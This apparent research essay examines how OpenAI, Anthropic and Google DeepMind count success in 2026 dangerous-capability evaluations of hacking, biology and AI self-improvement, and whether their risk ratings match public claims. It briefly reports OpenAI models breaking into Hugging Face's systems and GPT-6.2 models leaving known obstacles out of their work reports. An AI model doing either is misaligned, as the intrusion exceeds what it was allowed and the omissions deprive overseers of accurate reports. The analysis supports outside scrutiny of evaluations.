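Google DeepMind's decision on Gemini 2.5 Pro resembles OpenAI's on GPT-5.2-Codex. It rested partly on the model's inconsistent help with biology. Requiring consistent success is easier to defend for biology than for hacking, because a novice often can't tell a good protocol from a bad one. An expert could discard many of the bad protocols by reading them, so a developer that relies on inconsistency needs to say whose misuse it is ruling out.

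OpenAI published single-attempt scores, but its models could score much higher if allowed several attempts. In DeepMind's test of AI research skills, allowing several attempts raised the model's score almost fivefold.

Anthropic has moved away from counting rules such as its one-in-ten rule. Its 2024 policy required Anthropic, from the start, to show that a model fell short of each danger threshold. OpenAI applied the same principle to GPT-5.3-Codex, but only after the model had passed all three tests.

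The table lists the published decisions and, for Anthropic, the rule in its 2024 policy. "Undisclosed" means the developer's account of the test omits the detail.

| Developer | Model | Hazard | How the developer counted success | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2-Codex | Hacking | Puzzles: pass@12. Ranges: one success in 16. CVE-Bench: single attempts. Score needed for consistency undisclosed | Not High |
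| OpenAI | GPT-5.2-Codex | AI self-improvement | Pass@1 on two of four tests; number of runs on the code-change test undisclosed | High ruled out |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | Hacking | Same rules, with 15 ranges; successes per range undisclosed | Treated as High because not ruled out |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | AI self-improvement | Pass@1 on one of two tests; number of runs on the other undisclosed | High ruled out |
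| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Hacking | Best of five on ExploitBench; one and four attempts on SRE-Bench; number of runs against real software undisclosed | Critical |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Biology, High level | Average score against experts, with refusals counted as successes | Treated as High |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Biology, Critical level | Accuracy of predictions on four tests | Not Critical |
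| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | AI self-improvement | 32 of 41 faults diagnosed; attempts per fault undisclosed | Not High |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Biology | Whether help was consistent and complete at key stages | No dangerous capability found |
| Anthropic | Models under the October 2024 policy | Autonomous software work | Wide range of two-to-eight-hour tasks; no success rate set | More testing and faster preparation of safeguards |

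## Do developers choose the standard that suits their claim?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both described AI's contribution to their research in stronger terms to the public or to investors than in some of their risk documents. Most of these differences have a plausible innocent explanation, and in one case the risk rating was more alarming than the company's other description. Neither company publishes enough for outsiders to tell whether its standards differ for good reason or because the difference suits its claims.

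### When a choice of standard becomes bias

Holding different claims to different standards can be legitimate. The philosopher Richard Rudner defended the practice in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough to accept one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call the chance of such mistakes *inductive risk*.

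Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. The same finding can bear on many decisions, so no single threshold suits them all. A tester who followed Jeffrey would report a 30% chance that a model can help a novice make a weapon, and would not rate the model. Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports 30% has accepted the hypothesis that 30% is the right figure, and had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey's division of labour is also hard to maintain at an AI company, which both estimates the danger and decides whether to release the model.

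If values may influence the threshold, bias is harder to define. Torsten Wilholt argues in *Bias and Values in Scientific Research* (2009) that researchers are biased when they break a shared standard of their field to make a preferred result more likely. He discusses research on bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that imitates oestrogen. Some industry-funded studies that found no harm had used a strain of rat unusually insensitive to oestrogen. A developer could do something similar by giving a model one attempt at each task when the people who might misuse it can make a hundred.

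AI companies have few shared standards to break, but outsiders can hold each company to its own. Wilholt's definition then suggests three checks:

1. Did the company state its rule before it knew the result?
2. Does the threat model justify the rule?
3. Does the company apply the rule in the same way when the result is unwelcome?

A company can fail any of these checks through carelessness, so a failure doesn't prove a motive. Outsiders often can't complete even the first check. For example, OpenAI decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was too inconsistent to count as High for hacking, but didn't say what score would have been consistent enough.

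### OpenAI's research intern

Automated AI research is a good case for these checks because companies are proud of it and also list it as a danger. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met it. By "intern", OpenAI meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Three days before the announcement, the company had released GPT-6 Astra with a self-improvement rating below High, where High means the level of a good mid-career research engineer.

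The two statements are compatible, since an intern is not a mid-career engineer, but they rest on different ways of counting. OpenAI used an AI classifier to measure how often its agents succeeded at researchers' tasks, and left out cases with an uncertain outcome. People had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate on those tasks by more than half. For the risk rating, Astra had to diagnose 41 faults in experiments in one test, and its 32 correct diagnoses fell short of the threshold.

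OpenAI named its goal a year ahead, but the September post gives no success rate that an intern had to reach. Gear Live objects in *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) that OpenAI was marking itself against a goal and a definition it had chosen itself. OpenAI also assigns its own risk rating, so the same objection applies there.

Counting successes that needed help is reasonable for an intern, because the definition of an intern includes human direction. The rule behind the risk rating is harder to defend, because it can miss a model that speeds up research without replacing an engineer. Most of OpenAI's September evidence is about this kind of speedup. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by the research staff. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI says agents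 seem to be "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

In November, the risk rating was the more striking claim. On the 17th, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. The next day it published a follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimated that agents had completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October, up from 23% in March. That figure is an average, and agents' abilities vary widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

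An engineer who failed more than half of such assignments would hardly count as good. But the 46% covers all the agents the researchers were using in October, on the tasks they chose to hand over, not GPT-6.2 Astra specifically. Researchers tend to give harder tasks to agents they trust more, so the average could stay the same while the agents improved. If the figure did describe Astra, it would mean that OpenAI had rated the model High without requiring dependable success, which is the cautious way to treat a hazard.

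The November rating is the best evidence that OpenAI does not always reach the convenient conclusion about self-improvement. Mowshowitz, often a severe critic, credited the company with "admitting this rather than dodging". How much credit OpenAI deserves depends partly on whether it used the same tests and thresholds in September and November.

### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic's rule concerns the speed of progress, not a success rate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions in the policy that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

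The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

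Jeffrey would have wanted the public version to include the estimate and its uncertainty. "Not yet" may have been Anthropic's honest best guess, but it left out how close the call was. Waiting until the best guess passes the threshold makes sense only if a false alarm does as much harm as a missed danger, which is seldom true of an early warning. Anthropic's 2024 policy was more cautious, since a model counted as over the threshold unless the company could show otherwise. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

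The timing of the rule is also a reason for suspicion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. The new policy took effect in July, the last month that the August report covered, so its writers probably knew roughly how fast the company was moving. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company had replaced simple definitions with more specific ones. Outsiders can check a specific rule more easily, but a company that knows its own position can also set a specific threshold just beyond it. The public documents don't show whether Anthropic did this.

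According to Cotra, Anthropic was giving investors a different assessment by early November, when the filing for its share sale stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Three months of progress could explain the change, but the audience could too, because investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of such a filing.

Days later, METR published its own estimate, based on eleven weeks of access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was probably running at roughly double its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment,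 concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

She may be right, but the answer depends on two details of the rule. First, the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, whereas METR's baseline may include an unusually slow stretch, which would make the ratio too large. Second, if progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the added speed, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That is enough if AI only has to plausibly explain the increase, but not if it has to double the rate by itself.

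Anthropic could have quoted a much larger number. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, according to Brinsa. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra argues that gains of this size are compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Capabilities depend on both methods and computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If staff time and experiments matter equally to finding better methods, achieving this through faster staff alone takes a fourfold to ninefold speed-up, and more as the easy ideas run out. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a 12-fold staff speed-up while reporting only a doubling of overall progress.

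Google DeepMind's framework has separate danger levels for automating AI research and for accelerating it, which avoids the gap in OpenAI's rating. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached. Those verdicts alone don't show which standard DeepMind used. On the third check, DeepMind has at least one point in its favour, because its correction to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for AI research skills made the model look more dangerous.

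### What executives said and what the system cards said

On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". But OpenAI reported in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level and was treating the model as High only as a precaution.

Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, quotes Altman's post and a similar caveat from the company's blog. But she tells her readers the rating means OpenAI believes the model could meaningfully enable real harm. Altman had presented a precaution as a finding, and the finding was easier to repeat. The safeguards were the same either way, and a short post leaves little room for caveats. The post also told potential customers, on launch day, that the product was unusually powerful.

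The gap was wider at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the model probably marked the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by welcoming reporters to the "AGI era". On the same day, the system card rated Astra below a good mid-career engineer in AI research.

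The launch statement probably used a looser standard than the card. Programming is one of the things language models do best, so one would expect a system that outperforms people at most jobs to match a research engineer fairly early. Both statements could still be true, because most work is not AI research.

| 2026 | Developer | To the public or investors | In the risk document |
|---|---|---|---|
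| February | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high'" for hacking | No definitive evidence, but treated as High |
| September | OpenAI | Astra probably marks the arrival of AGI, and OpenAI has a research intern | Astra is below High for self-improvement |
| November | OpenAI | Agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided | GPT-6.2 Astra is High for self-improvement |
| August and November | Anthropic | "May imminently meet" its threshold for acceleration (November) | Research is not yet twice as fast (August) |

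In every row except OpenAI's November one, the company made the stronger claim to the public or investors. People noticed several of these cases because they looked odd, so the table can't be used to estimate how often such gaps occur.

### Do warnings advertise power?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies' warnings about their own models are also advertising. OpenAI faced this accusation in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, for fear of misuse. The dispute resumed in 2026, when Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing the model's skill at hacking.

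AISI tested the model on a practice network, so the evidence of its skill did not come only from Anthropic, which sells it. This answers part of the criticism of the company, though an accurate warning can also be good publicity.

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. OpenAI's September post is unusually specific about what the company gave up. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking skills. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. About 85% of that computing power went to other models instead, so by these figures the total across all models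 fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI therefore slowed work on its most important product but left very little of its hardware idle. The slowdown makes it hard to dismiss the warning as pure advertising, although OpenAI gave up less than the word "pause" suggests.

OpenAI says it publishes such figures because people can't debate AI properly without knowing what the leading companies' systems can do. It adds that having reasons to automate research does not make rapid self-improvement a good goal. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning at the same time, calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. A company that wanted only prestige would have little reason to ask for rules that bind it, though such rules might burden smaller rivals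 more.

### Do risk reports understate capability?

Stein-Perlman (2025) complained that companies mostly don't explain what result would have changed their minds. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 put the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research at "very low". METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but judged that the report did not establish it. METR found that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants and had counted one missing answer as a negative. It also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully.

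The miscounted answer and the overlooked acceleration both made the danger look smaller, as one would expect if the company preferred that result. But two errors are too few to establish a pattern, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version after the review. Mowshowitz criticized the August report more generally. In his view, it contained concessions to several of his objections, but its conclusions did not reflect them.

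Anthropic also limits what others can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply quoted by Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious reason, because anyone who worries about the speed of AI research should not want its methods to spread, but a company with something to hide could give the same one.

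Critics who accuse companies of hype and critics who accuse them of playing down danger might both be right. A company benefits from sounding powerful at a launch, and from a low rating whenever a high one would trigger expensive safeguards. Altman's post fits this account, since OpenAI had already decided to apply the safeguards and the stronger wording added no expense. OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra does not fit, unless the High level for self-improvement requires little beyond what the company was already doing.

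### Innocent explanations

A developer may change its standard for purely technical reasons. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be useful. OpenAI replaced one of its own tests for the same reason and another because some of its problems were unsolvable. But a top score is no reason to believe that a model lacks the skill, so a company that retires a saturated test needs new evidence if it still rules out the danger.

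OpenAI could have an AI intern in September without a High rating because it was asking two different questions, based on different threat models. The difference in threat models is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI asked about replacing an engineer when it had so much evidence about acceleration.

A chief executive, a securities lawyer and a safety team also write for different readers and may never see one another's drafts. This probably fully explains Altman's "hits". It excuses the people involved more than the company, which could easily have someone compare launch statements with the system card before publishing either.

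It is unclear whether anyone has systematically compared developers' advertising with their risk documents. Stein-Perlman's review made a different comparison, between the conclusions of evaluation reports and the evidence behind them. A proper study would cover every major release over a year or two and collect all the claims about a given skill from the launch material and the system card. Readers who did not know which document a claim came from would then record how its author had counted success. If developers choose standards for convenience, they will tend to advertise skills based on occasional or assisted success, and to rule out dangers because success was not reliable.

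### What a developer would have to disclose

Outsiders could apply the three checks properly if developers published a few more numbers with each claim.

| Disclosure | What outsiders could check | Example of what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts and successes on every task | Whether failures are random or confined to certain tasks, and what several attempts would achieve | How many attempts GPT-6 Astra had at each of the 41 faults |
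| Limits on time, tokens and money, and any human help | Whether a real user could do better than the testers | How many failed tests lie behind Astra's attacks on real software |
| Cost per success | Whether retrying is affordable | What OpenAI's research agents spend for each task they complete |
| A decision rule, dated before the tests | Whether the company moved the threshold | The score at which GPT-5.2-Codex would have been consistent enough |

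How to interpret Astra's result on the 41 faults depends on how many attempts the model had at each. If it had one attempt at each, its 32 successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 89% for its long-run success rate on faults of this kind, so the test could not rule out a rate above a threshold of, say, 85%. If it had several attempts, counting the successes on each fault could show whether it was close to solving the other nine.

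Developers should also disclose who or what did the scoring. OpenAI's system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, says the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A classifier that relied on an agent's own report would count some failures as successes.

The decision rule is the most important of these disclosures, because a company that already knows its results can find a reasonable-sounding rule to fit almost any of them. Medicine had a similar problem with researchers who measured many outcomes and reported the most flattering ones. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial, including its main outcome, before they enrol the first patient.

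Anthropic objects to fixing tests in advance because they may miss new risks or prove too cautious. A company could address this by publishing dated amendments. It could immediately apply amendments that make a model harder to clear, and wait until the next model to apply those that make one easier to clear. OpenAI has called for a legal requirement that AI companies publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, and says it wants common ways of measuring that progress. Common measures would supply the shared standard that Wilholt's definition of bias needs.

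Counts, costs and thresholds reveal little about how to attack a network or train a model, so secrecy is a weak reason to withhold most of them. When evidence is sensitive, a company can let an outside group see all of it and publish the group's conclusions. METR's work at Anthropic came close to this. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. An outside group would be in a stronger position if the company had to commit to publishing specific figures before anyone saw the results.
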